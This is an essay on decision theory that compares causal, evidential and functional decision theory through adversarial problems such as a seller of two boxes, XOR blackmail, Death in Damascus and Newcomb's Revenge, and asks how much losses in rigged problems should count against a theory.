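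Such a problem is adversarial, but it is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because Carl's payoff depends only on his choice and a forecast of it. A good rock-paper-scissors player also studies her opponent's habits and picks throws that beat them, and people don't usually consider the game unfair to him.

### Two boxes for sale

The seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, so if she expected him to buy neither, both contain $3. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. The buyer knows all this, and he has no coin or other way to make his choice unpredictable.

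Whichever box he buys, it contains money only if she was wrong. On average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT and FDT agents therefore buy nothing. Carl does a different sum, because his choice can't affect what the seller did yesterday. Before he chooses, let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be his probabilities that she predicted B1, B2 and neither. These add up to 1, and each box is full unless she predicted that he would buy it:

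- P(B1 is full) = *p*₀ + *p*₂
- P(B2 is full) = *p*₀ + *p*₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. The corresponding box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to Carl, which is at least $0.50 more than the price, so he buys it.

Both figures are correct, although they seem to conflict. Suppose Carl initially thinks each box is 50 per cent likely to be full. Buying B1 gives him evidence that the seller expected him to buy it, so his estimate of its contents falls from $1.50 to $0.75. By then he agrees with her that it was a bad purchase. He could have foreseen this, but under CDT he can't take it into account when choosing, because buying the box is evidence that it is empty but doesn't cause it to be empty.

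The seller can profit even if she is right less than 75 per cent of the time. Carl always buys a box, so she could guess which one correctly half the time by tossing a coin, and she only needs to do better than that. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. Carl then values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but gets back an average of 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

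An extra step turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. Carl knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. Refusing both offers would have cost him nothing. A Dutch book is a set of deals that guarantees a loss, and philosophers have long used Dutch books to argue that agents should maximise expected utility.

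When a CDT agent wants to bind her later self in Newcomb's problem, it is because she loses her influence over the money once the prediction is made. Carl loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. If he chose his whole plan on Monday and could stick to it, he would avoid paying the $0.20, but this doesn't help him when the seller makes only the Tuesday offer.

### Replies on behalf of CDT

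It is hard to deny that the seller can predict a CDT agent that is a computer program and makes no random choices, since anyone with its code can run a copy. A coin gives the buyer only limited help. Carl never strictly prefers tossing it to buying the box that looks better, so he tosses it only when the two boxes look equally good, and even then CDT allows him to choose alphabetically instead. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing then loses him money, so he doesn't do it and faces the original offer again.

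In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the assumption that Carl should use the probabilities he had before deliberating. In the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice. No option meets this condition. When Carl is about to buy B1, B2 looks better, and when he is about to buy neither, both look worth buying. Schwarz concludes that Carl should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, Carl makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz thinks buying neither box is then intuitively better than buying one.

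This version of CDT doesn't recommend that Carl buy a box, so it avoids the objection that CDT recommends a loss. But Schwarz's preference for buying neither doesn't come from the causal calculation, so the formula needs an addition to protect Carl. An agent who was sure that he would buy neither would think each box at least 75 per cent likely to be full, and so worth at least $2.25.

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss one possible addition to CDT. Carl could consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each option by whichever set gives it the lowest expected value. He would then buy neither box. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the second box adds $1,000 whatever he believes. The modified theory keeps the part of CDT that its supporters care about most, but it no longer tells an agent to maximise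 expected value by a single set of probabilities.

### A letter about termites

EDT agents have a weakness of their own. In a case devised by Soares and Fallenstein and usually called XOR blackmail ("XOR" is logicians' shorthand for "exactly one of the two"), a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter. According to the letter, he has sent it because exactly one of these is true:

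- the house has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and she will not pay

He sends the letter only when this is so, and we can suppose his predictions never fail. He threatens nothing, and Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma* to calling this blackmail.

| | The house has termites | The house has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
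| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Suppose the letter reaches Eve, the EDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples. She knows that the letter is true, so paying would prove that she has no termites and refusing would prove that she does. She would much rather learn that she has lost $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying can't affect whether she has termites, because that was settled before the predictor wrote to her. Being someone who pays only means that she gets the letter when her house is sound instead of when it is infested.

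If one house in a hundred has termites, payers lose an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, while refusers lose $10,000. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) put the difference at $1,000 because they also count the payment for payers whose houses are infested, even though those payers never get a letter. Refusing is better either way, and CDT and FDT agents refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Eells's tickle defence doesn't help Eve, because she pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly.

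An evidentialist can answer by looking only at people who receive the letter. Those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so anyone who asks "why ain'cha rich?" should side with Eve. Refusers do better only if we also count the homeowners who never receive one. Functional decision theorists count them, just as they count the people who see an empty box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists don't need to, because they refuse on the grounds that paying removes no termites.

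Another answer is to replace ordinary EDT with updateless EDT, which selects a policy before any letter arrives. At that point, Eve would regard a commitment to refuse as good news, since it would save her $990 on average, so under updateless EDT she should refuse. This preserves evidential reasoning in general but means accepting the objection to ordinary EDT.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) gives a similar case without a predictor, so it avoids the objection that nobody will ever meet such a being. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. They put him through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90 per cent if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too, and then they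 erase his memory. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should think torture 90 per cent likely. If he does pay, he may have rigged the light himself in the previous round, so the probability is between 50 and 90 per cent. Under EDT he should pay because torture is then less likely given his evidence, although the coin landed long ago. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that these probabilities depend on a disputed view of what John learns from the light when he can't tell which round he is in. On a rival view, torture is no less likely if he pays.

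### Blackmail, and blackmailers who adapt

In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail problem, both CDT and EDT agents lose money. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents both pay when they get her message, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. She predicts this, so she blackmails them.

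Fiona, the FDT agent, refuses even with the message in her hand, and so a perfect predictor never sends her one. An imperfect predictor sometimes will. Let *q* be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The average losses are:

- Payers: $1,000
- Refusers: *q* × $1,000,000

Under FDT, Fiona should refuse if *q* is below 0.1 per cent and pay if it is above. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.09 per cent as an example of an error rate at which she should refuse, because refusing would cost $900. Their example of when to pay is 0.011 per cent, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110. They presumably meant 0.11 per cent, which gives $1,100.

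Schwarz thinks that if paying a blackmailer $1 would save a man from ruin, the man should obviously pay, no matter how useful it may be to be known as someone who refuses.

So far the blackmailer has left refusers alone, because blackmailing one costs her $1,000,000. Since a payment brings her only $1,000, she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure of being paid. But she could make herself indiscriminate, for instance by setting the program to run on everyone whatever she predicts. If Fiona takes this as settled, refusing no longer prevents the blackmail, so under FDT she should pay. A blackmailer who foresees this will make herself indiscriminate and collect the $1,000.

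Fiona could instead refuse every blackmailer, including those who have adapted. Becoming indiscriminate would then cost the blackmailer $1,000,000, and a blackmailer who could foresee that wouldn't do it. Which policy is better depends on whether the blackmailer adapted in response to a prediction about Fiona or would have been indiscriminate anyway. Each side wants the other to have to adapt to it, like the person who writes down 9 when dividing $10 with a program that can predict him.

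Even a few stubborn blackmailers can change the answer. Suppose a fraction *m* of them blackmail everybody regardless of what they predict, and Fiona can't tell which kind she faces. If she refuses to pay, she loses *m* × $1,000,000 on average. If she is a payer, the selective blackmailers will target her too, and she loses $1,000 each time. She should therefore pay if *m* is more than one in a thousand. The stubborn blackmailers have the same effect on her as predictors who make mistakes, so FDT's advantage in this problem depends on who the blackmailers are as well as how well they predict.

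### Death and the random coin

In some adversarial problems, the agent loses whatever it chooses. One is Death in Damascus, the problem that keeps some reinforcement learners switching between two cities. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly, Carl values his life at $1,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs him $1. He will die in either city, so he may as well stay and save the dollar, as EDT and FDT agents do.

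If Carl is 90 per cent sure that he will stay, he thinks Death is 90 per cent likely to be in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 to him and fleeing $899. But if he leans towards Aleppo, he must think Death is more likely to be there, so he can't simply settle on fleeing. In Joyce's version of CDT, he adjusts his beliefs until neither city looks better, which happens when he thinks it 50.05 per cent likely that he will stay. He may then choose either city, so he may pay $1 to travel to Aleppo and die there.

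The philosopher Arif Ahmed added an offer that makes a much larger difference. The journey is now free, and for $1 a merchant will sell Carl a random coin to decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether he buys the coin but not how it will land. Buying it gives Carl an even chance of survival, for an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Without it he is certain to die, so EDT and FDT agents buy it.

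Carl doesn't. Whatever he believes, he thinks that at least one city is 50 per cent likely or more to be free of Death. Going there seems worth at least $500, and the coin is worth only $499. He turns it down even though he knows that everyone who turns it down dies. (If he judged each option by the worst of several sets of probabilities, he would buy it, because it is worth $499 wherever Death is.)

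Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT here. It argues that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death can predict people so well but can't predict a coin, and that the case for buying the coin becomes unclear once we consider particular explanations. For a computer program, at least, the explanation is simple. Death can run a copy of the program, but the coin isn't part of the program. Buying the coin still looks right in that case.

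Levinstein and Soares also describe a version with a third destination, Mount Olympus, and no coin. If Carl dies there, he gets to talk to the gods, which leaves him $500 better off after the cost of the climb. If he survives there, he ends up $1 worse off. Since Death will be wherever he goes, climbing the mountain is worth $500 and going to either city is worth nothing. But wherever Death is, Carl would do better in either city than on the mountain. Climbing is therefore dominated, and no standard version of CDT, including Schwarz's, permits it. A committed two-boxer will see this as Newcomb's problem again and won't be persuaded.

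### When exploitation is evidence against a theory

We can learn something about an agent's decision theory from her loss to an opponent if the opponent needed to know only what she would choose, she knew how the problem worked, and she could have chosen better.

The seller, the blackmailer and Death need to know only what Carl would choose, since they would all do as well against Tilda, who has a table of his choices. The demon in Newcomb's Revenge doesn't meet this condition, because it has to know what the agent would choose in a different game. The seller who watches for randomising is a borderline case. If the buyer tosses a coin, that is an act, and she can penalise it like any other. If she instead scans his brain for a counting rhyme, she is penalising the way he decides.

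The agent must know the set-up because any theory does badly on false information. If the letter about termites had been a lie, Eve's payment would show only that she had been deceived. The smoking lesion problem is weak evidence against EDT because the EDT agent has to be ignorant of how the people around her decide, but Carl knows every rule of the seller's offer. The seller does not need to know what is in the boxes to win. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an outside predictor could fill them, and if the seller never looked inside, she would know no more than Carl does.

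It is harder to say whether a better choice was available, because the answer can depend on whether we imagine a miracle that changes only the agent's act or compare her with someone who was always disposed to choose differently.

| Problem | Who loses | Alternative | Gain if a miracle changes the act | Gain from a different disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes at $1 | CDT agents | Buy neither | $0.25 | $0.25 |
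| Termite letter (1 per cent of houses infested) | EDT agents | Refuse | $1,000 | $990 |
| Mechanical blackmail (perfect predictor) | CDT and EDT agents | Refuse | −$999,000 | $1,000 |
| Death in Damascus with the coin | CDT agents | Buy the coin | $499 | $499 |

The usual defence of CDT in Newcomb's problem is that such a miracle would make Carl poorer. This defence doesn't apply when he buys one of the seller's boxes or turns down the coin, because by both measures he would have done better to choose otherwise. These losses are therefore better evidence against CDT than his low payoff in Newcomb's problem.

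A causal decision theorist can still point out that, whichever act an agent chooses, another would have been better given the seller's prediction. When Carl buys B1, B2 is full at least 75 per cent of the time, so if he had bought B2 instead and the prediction had stayed the same, he would have gained at least $1.25 on average over buying nothing. An agent who buys neither box would also have done better on average by buying one, since both are usually full. The causal test therefore doesn't show that either buying nothing or buying B1 is right.

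Mechanical blackmail is weaker evidence. Once the program is running, refusing leads to disaster, and Carl and Eve can say that the better choice was no longer open to them. Only someone who already judges acts by the dispositions behind them will count their payment as a mistake. The disagreement over Bomb is the same, except that here a blackmailer has a reason to set up the situation.

### How much the opponent has to know

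None of these opponents has to know that the victim follows a particular theory. The seller needs to know that a buyer will take one of the boxes, and to guess which one a little better than chance. A record of his past purchases may be enough. She would profit equally from a man who buys whichever box is a prettier colour, but his loss would not be an argument against CDT. Carl's loss is an argument against it because CDT prescribes the pattern of choices that she exploits. Whether his choices fit the theory doesn't depend on whether he calculates expected values or has inner states that represent them.

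Knowing how an agent reasons can even mislead an opponent. Evan calculates as Carl does but misreads the boxes' labels. Suppose the seller studies his reasoning, predicts that he will decide on B1, and puts $3 in B2. Evan decides on B1 but picks up B2 by mistake, and makes a $2 profit. To take money from him, the seller would have to ignore his reasoning and watch which box he picks up.

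## How much a loss in a rigged problem should count

Carl could have kept his money by refusing to buy either of the seller's boxes. Fiona, the FDT agent, cannot avoid her loss in Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. She makes the best choice the game offers and still leaves with a million dollars less than Carl. Defenders of FDT call the game unfair and set the result aside, but they need to justify doing so because she still ends up poorer.

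*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog's attack on FDT, argues that a loss in a rigged problem should not count against a theory. For every problem rigged to punish a theory, somebody can describe a mirror problem that rewards it by the same amount. The two cancel out, so only fair problems can decide which theory is best.

### Newcomb's Apology

Newcomb's Apology is the mirror image of Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but this time the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the player would take *one* box in the original problem. Everyone again takes both boxes, because the predictor doesn't respond to what anyone does in this game. The post adds a second pair of problems, in which a mind reader gives a million dollars to anyone who uses a certain theory.

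| Problem | Fiona (FDT) | Carl (CDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Prize for using CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Prize for using FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Suppose we give each problem a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and score each theory by its weighted total. If the Revenge and the Apology have equal weights, together they add the same amount to both scores, and the same is true of the two prizes. The scores then differ only because of Newcomb's problem, where Fiona gets $999,000 more than Carl. With a weight of 0.2 on every problem, she scores $600,400 and he scores $400,600.

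Newcomb's problem also has a mirror, in which the predictor fills box B only for people it expects to take both boxes, but this mirror doesn't cancel the original. Fiona and Carl would both take both boxes and get $1,001,000 each. Fiona adapts because this predictor responds to what she does in the game she is playing. Carl can't adapt to the Apology in the same way. So when somebody reverses the rule of a fair problem, a good decision-maker can change her choice and still do well, but in a rigged problem she can't.

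The cancelling depends on how we pair the problems, though. A causal decision theorist could pair Newcomb's problem with the Revenge, leaving the Apology unpaired. Over those two problems, Fiona collects $1,001,000 and Carl $1,002,000. The totals therefore depend on which problems someone has thought to list.

Giving a rigged problem and its mirror image equal weight also needs a reason. The post defends equal weights by analogy. For all we can prove, a five-dimensional creature that secretly loves being tortured might control everyone else's body. Nobody treats this as a reason to torture people, and such creatures might equally well hate it. Equal weights are sensible when we have no evidence either way, but one problem can be more common than its mirror image. For example, Bentham's Bulldog points out that academic philosophers would think him silly if he adopted FDT, which would make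 him sad. People on some internet forums would presumably think him silly for defending CDT, so whether the two effects cancel out depends on how much time he spends with each group.

The post partly accepts this. It compares the full range of rigged problems to the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, under these theorems, no general method of learning or searching beats any other on average across all possible problems. The post advises anyone who runs into such a theorem to get a prior, meaning a view about which problems are likely. But then the equal weights are part of somebody's prior, and the payoffs alone don't justify them.

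### Does the demon have to deceive anyone?

The post gives another reason for discounting the Revenge. It assumes that predictors work by simulating the player, and that players know everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations they might be in. A simulated Fiona who is offered Newcomb's problem therefore knows that she may be in the demon's simulation. If she knows that the actual game is the Revenge, she takes both boxes, and the real Fiona collects $1,001,000. On this account, the real Fiona loses only if the demon tricks the simulated one into thinking that the offer is genuine.

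Any theory can win if problems may involve deception. A commenter on the post imagines telling agents that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. CDT, EDT and FDT agents all choose A and get nothing. An agent following "Bad Decision Theory", which recommends the opposite of whatever CDT does, chooses B and gets $10.

But the demon in Schwarz's game has only "tried to detect" what the player would do, and it could do that from ordinary evidence, without simulating anybody. The predictor in Gallow's dialogue uses brain scans, psychometric tests and social media accounts. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* itself remarks that people constantly reveal which rules they follow, sometimes in long blog posts. Suppose Fiona sincerely wrote last year that she would take one box. The demon could read this and leave the opaque box empty without lying to anyone or deceiving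 a simulation.

A defender of FDT could still appeal to the requirement that players know everything in advance. If Fiona had known last year that she would meet this demon and never play the original game, FDT would have given her good reason to become a two-boxer. So her loss does depend on ignorance, if not on deception. But if Carl always had advance warning and could bind himself, he too would get the million in Newcomb's problem, and Fiona would lose her lead there. According to the post, CDT has no good way of committing an agent in advance, but whether Carl can keep a commitment depends on his psychology rather than his theory.

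### The break-even point

Suppose a person will face either Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge, and neither the predictor nor the demon makes mistakes. Let *p* be the proportion of cases that are the original problem. Her average payoff depends on her disposition in the original:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000

The one-boxing disposition does better when

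*p* × $999,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

which means that *p* must be more than 1,000,000 ÷ 1,999,000, or about 50.03 per cent. The figure is slightly over half because a one-boxer gives up $1,000 in the original problem, while nobody gives up anything in the Revenge.

The break-even point barely moves if the predictor and the demon are each right 99 per cent of the time. But if the demon is right only 60 per cent of the time, it costs one-boxers $200,000 on average, and one-boxing breaks even when the original problem makes up only about 17 per cent of the cases. The break-even point also depends on the stakes. The discussion below the post includes a "Mini Newcomb", with $1 and $1,000 at stake, and a "Bloody Revenge", with $1 million and $1 billion, in which the payoff depends on what the agent would do in Mini Newcomb. Taking one box in Mini Newcomb is the better disposition only if fewer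 than about one case in a million is a Bloody Revenge.

An FDT agent who knew that both games existed would do this sum and, unless Bloody Revenge was that rare, take both boxes in Mini Newcomb. She loses to the demon only if her disposition is fixed or she misjudges the proportions. The reply that introduces these games concludes that Mini Newcomb has no answer in isolation, because the theory must be told which problems the agent might face and how much each one counts. This is a large concession from someone defending FDT, since the usual claim is simply that FDT agents take one box.

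The same sum can include the Apology. If *n*, *r* and *a* are the proportions of cases that are Newcomb's problem, the Revenge and the Apology, the one-boxing disposition does better when

*n* × $999,000 + *a* × $1,000,000 > *r* × $1,000,000

The symmetry argument assumes that *a* equals *r*, in which case any *n* above zero is enough. Without that assumption, the result depends roughly on whether the Revenge is more common than the other two combined.

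### How common are these problems?

Schwarz thinks we need more information about the world to say which disposition would do better. One of his readers replied that vengeful demons are rare, whereas people constantly decide whether to trust each other by judging each other's character. The reader was relying on *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (Soares 2014), which claims that most decisions involving other people resemble Newcomb's problem. We form impressions of strangers almost at once, often from expressions and tones of voice that they can't control. These impressions are somewhat accurate, and we act on them.

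Soares gives the example of a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets a job worth $100,000, whether she then acts boldly or timidly. If she comes across as shy, she gets nothing for acting timidly and loses $10 for acting boldly, because the interviewer laughs at her. Candidates come across as confident if they expect to act boldly and as shy if they expect to act timidly. In the interview, Carl reasons that acting timidly can't cost him anything and might save him $10. He knows in advance that he will reason this way, so he comes across as shy and doesn't get the job.

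The signal doesn't have to be reliable. If candidates' manner matches their later behaviour only 60 per cent of the time, the average payoffs are:

- Bold candidates: 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $10 = $59,996
- Timid candidates: 0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000

This situation is much more ordinary than a game with a nearly infallible predictor. But Soares admits that many such situations cause no trouble for CDT, because what others know about the agent hardly affects her payoff. People also do well in most of the remaining situations, since they care about reputation, honour and fairness. And a CDT agent who knew the interview was coming would commit to being bold.

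The count also depends on what qualifies as Newcomb-like. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* includes any case in which a choice correlates with the outcome through something other than its direct physical consequences, for example because people with different genes behave differently. By that definition the smoking lesion counts, even though Carl and Fiona both smoke in it. Arbital suggests that voting may be the most realistic case, since a large electorate probably includes people similar to any given voter. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that people vote because they value taking part, a reason that a causal decision theorist can easily accept.

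FDT may give an agent no advantage even when someone is reading her. Another commenter argues that a human driver who picks up Parfit's hitchhiker goes by facial expressions and isn't running the hitchhiker's algorithm, so under FDT the hitchhiker shouldn't pay. This is MacAskill's objection about predictors who go by nationality, and it applies to most of Soares's examples. Newcomb-like problems could therefore be very common without FDT agents often doing better than other agents.

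Everyday life offers some evidence about the rigged problems. A landlord who prefers tenants with a record of honest dealing elsewhere sets people a problem like the Apology, and a gang that admits only people who would betray a friend sets one like the Revenge. Most people meet more landlords like this than such gangs, so *a* is probably larger than *r*, which is better for one-boxers than the symmetry argument assumes. But the landlords are rewarding trustworthiness, and as Schwarz said in his answer to the reader, a CDT agent can be trustworthy if he wants to keep his promises. Schwarz would agree that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison, but real people also care about each other and about doing the right thing.

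We could stop looking for a definition of fairness and score theories on the problems that agents can expect to face. If one theory did well on some of these and a second did well on the rest, an agent could combine them by working out which kind of problem she faced and applying the better theory. This would work if she lost money only by making bad choices in the problem at hand, but it wouldn't protect her from the Revenge, because she would recognise the demon too late.

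### Success-first decision theory

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) defends the idea that we should judge decision theories by their results. Greene compares decision theorists to pharmacists testing drugs, except that the experiments are imaginary. He borrows the approach from the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. According to standard game theory, they should choose at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling thought that if some rule beats chance here, the best such rule is a rational one, whatever its justification.

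To run an experiment of this sort, Greene describes all the agent's beliefs that bear on her decision. He imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and works out the average results of different acts or different theories. In Newcomb's problem, varying only the act favours taking both boxes, while varying the theory before the prediction favours taking one. Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers really disagree about what to vary, not about how to define expected utility.

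By this test, EDT's success in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate it, because that success doesn't generalise. When both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT agents both tend to end up poor, so a follower of some third theory could ask them both "why ain'cha rich?" In the smoking lesion problem, followers of a theory that recommends abstaining miss out on the pleasure of smoking without preventing any cancer.

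FDT passes both these tests, but by the same reasoning its success should also generalise to the Revenge. Greene excludes some experiments, in part by requiring that the rewards not essentially refer to the agent's theory. If a demon kills everyone who uses CDT, he says, that doesn't count against CDT, just as a flu treatment isn't ineffective because somebody has poisoned all the patients who received it. This condition excludes the brain scanner and the prizes for using CDT or FDT, but not the Revenge, where the demon responds to a predicted choice and pays any two-boxer, whatever theory she uses.

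His two other conditions, accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, don't exclude it either. Greene (2013) had already argued in *Rationality and Success* that we should judge ways of deciding by how reliably they produce what we value, given what the agent believes. That deals with cases where a demon deceives the agent, but Schwarz's demon can tell Fiona the truth about everything.

A success-first theorist therefore has to count Fiona's loss and decide how much weight to give it. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment. He claims only that the rational act is the one recommended by the theory that does best in the experiment under study. If we study Newcomb's problem alone, that theory recommends taking one box. If we study a world that contains both games, its recommendation depends on the break-even point.

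### Why winning is not enough

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni consider four things that "winning" could mean and argue that every version of this approach needs principles that don't come from success.

Success could mean never following a plan that is certain to leave the agent worse off than another plan would. But agents with very different beliefs can all meet this standard, so it rules out very little. Success could instead mean doing well in the long run, but the theorems that guarantee this assume that the agent can try different strategies as often as she likes and see how each one turned out. Some mistakes are permanent, though, and some outcomes can't be observed.

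A third possibility is relying on whatever has worked in the past. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that gut feeling may be a good guide to people's characters but a bad one to the stock market. We trust a method's record only if we think that whatever made it work is still operating, and we can't learn that from the record alone. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems for the same point, that a method's future performance depends on which problems come up. The last possibility is giving the answers that seem right in particular cases. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't accept a strong feeling that refusing to pay after the termite letter "wins" as a measure of performance.

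Clifton and DiGiovanni think we also need principles that we accept because they seem right in themselves, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. One commenter objected that these principles are pragmatic too, since we would drop them if they kept leading us to false conclusions. They had anticipated this objection with an argument from Yudkowsky. The hypothesis that Occam's razor works until a certain date and then stops fits all the evidence up to that date. We reject it because it is more complicated, and that reasoning uses Occam's razor again.

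The symmetry argument gives the Revenge and the Apology equal weights by applying the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. That may be a good principle, but FDT agents' performance in decision problems doesn't establish it.

### Each theory wins by its own measure

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the argument is more circular than this. FDT comes first if its defenders count only the utility that depends on the agent's algorithm, but causal decision theory comes first if we count only what the act causes, and evidential decision theory comes first if we count what the act is evidence for. One of the post's defenders replied that everyone at least agrees on which outcomes are better, since nobody wants to die in a desert. But people who agree on that can still disagree about whether to compare the results of a single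 choice or the results of generally deciding in a certain way, which can differ.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that EDT agents do better than others in the smoking lesion problem, because they are less likely to smoke and so are healthier on average. This confuses comparing acts with comparing theories. In a population where people mostly follow their cravings, those who abstain are healthier than those who smoke. But a committed EDT agent abstains whether or not she has the lesion. If 20 per cent of people have it, whatever their theory, then on Yudkowsky and Soares's figures the cancer rate is 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.6 per cent among both EDT and FDT agents. The FDT agents also get to enjoy smoking, so the EDT agents do worse overall.

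Schwarz proposes another measure, based on how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however they arose. On that measure, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. For instance, Carl, the CDT agent, gets $1,000 more than Fiona, the FDT agent, when both transparent boxes are full, and he avoids ruin when blackmailed. But this measure gives full weight to situations that one agent or the other rarely reaches. Schwarz admits he can't prove his measure is better.

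### Choosing a disposition, designing an agent, judging an act

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* suggests that the right comparison depends on what we want a theory for. Someone choosing a disposition for herself should count losses in rigged problems at full value, weighted by their probability, even though the problems are unfair. In Greene's analogy, the poison doesn't make the flu treatment ineffective, but a patient who knows about it still shouldn't take the treatment. The person choosing a disposition can ignore any demon that has already judged her, because changing her disposition now won't change what it put in the box. Greene's experiments on theories similarly start when the agent can first adopt one.

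A designer also has to consider those demons if they will examine the agent she builds. Schwarz imagines an environment where somebody offers FDT agents a choice between bad and worse options, and CDT agents great ones. The designer would be wise not to build an FDT agent there. One reader answered that this can hardly count against FDT, because no decision theory can solve such a problem. The agent can't choose its way out, but the designer can avoid the problem by building a different agent. If the environment penalises a way of reasoning, she may not even have to change the agent's choices. For example, if a brain scanner penalises Carl's calculations, she could build Tilda, who uses her table, instead.

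She can also change what the agent wants. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. Suppose that in the twin prisoner's dilemma each twin values the other's money as much as its own. If the other twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 to the agent and defecting is worth $1,001,000. If the other twin defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting is worth $2,000. So under CDT both should cooperate, and each gets a million dollars. The same agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in our world.

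These results are much less useful for judging an act. Taking both boxes in the Revenge is right under CDT, EDT and FDT alike, so Fiona's poverty can't show that she chose badly. It could count against taking one box in the original problem, but only for someone who already thinks that the rewards of having a disposition settle whether acting on it is rational. Anyone who uses Carl's poverty in Newcomb's problem as evidence against two-boxing assumes something like this, so they need an independent reason to ignore Fiona's. A causal decision theorist who rejects this reasoning can't cite the Revenge as evidence for CDT, and can use it only to show one-boxers what their own standard implies.
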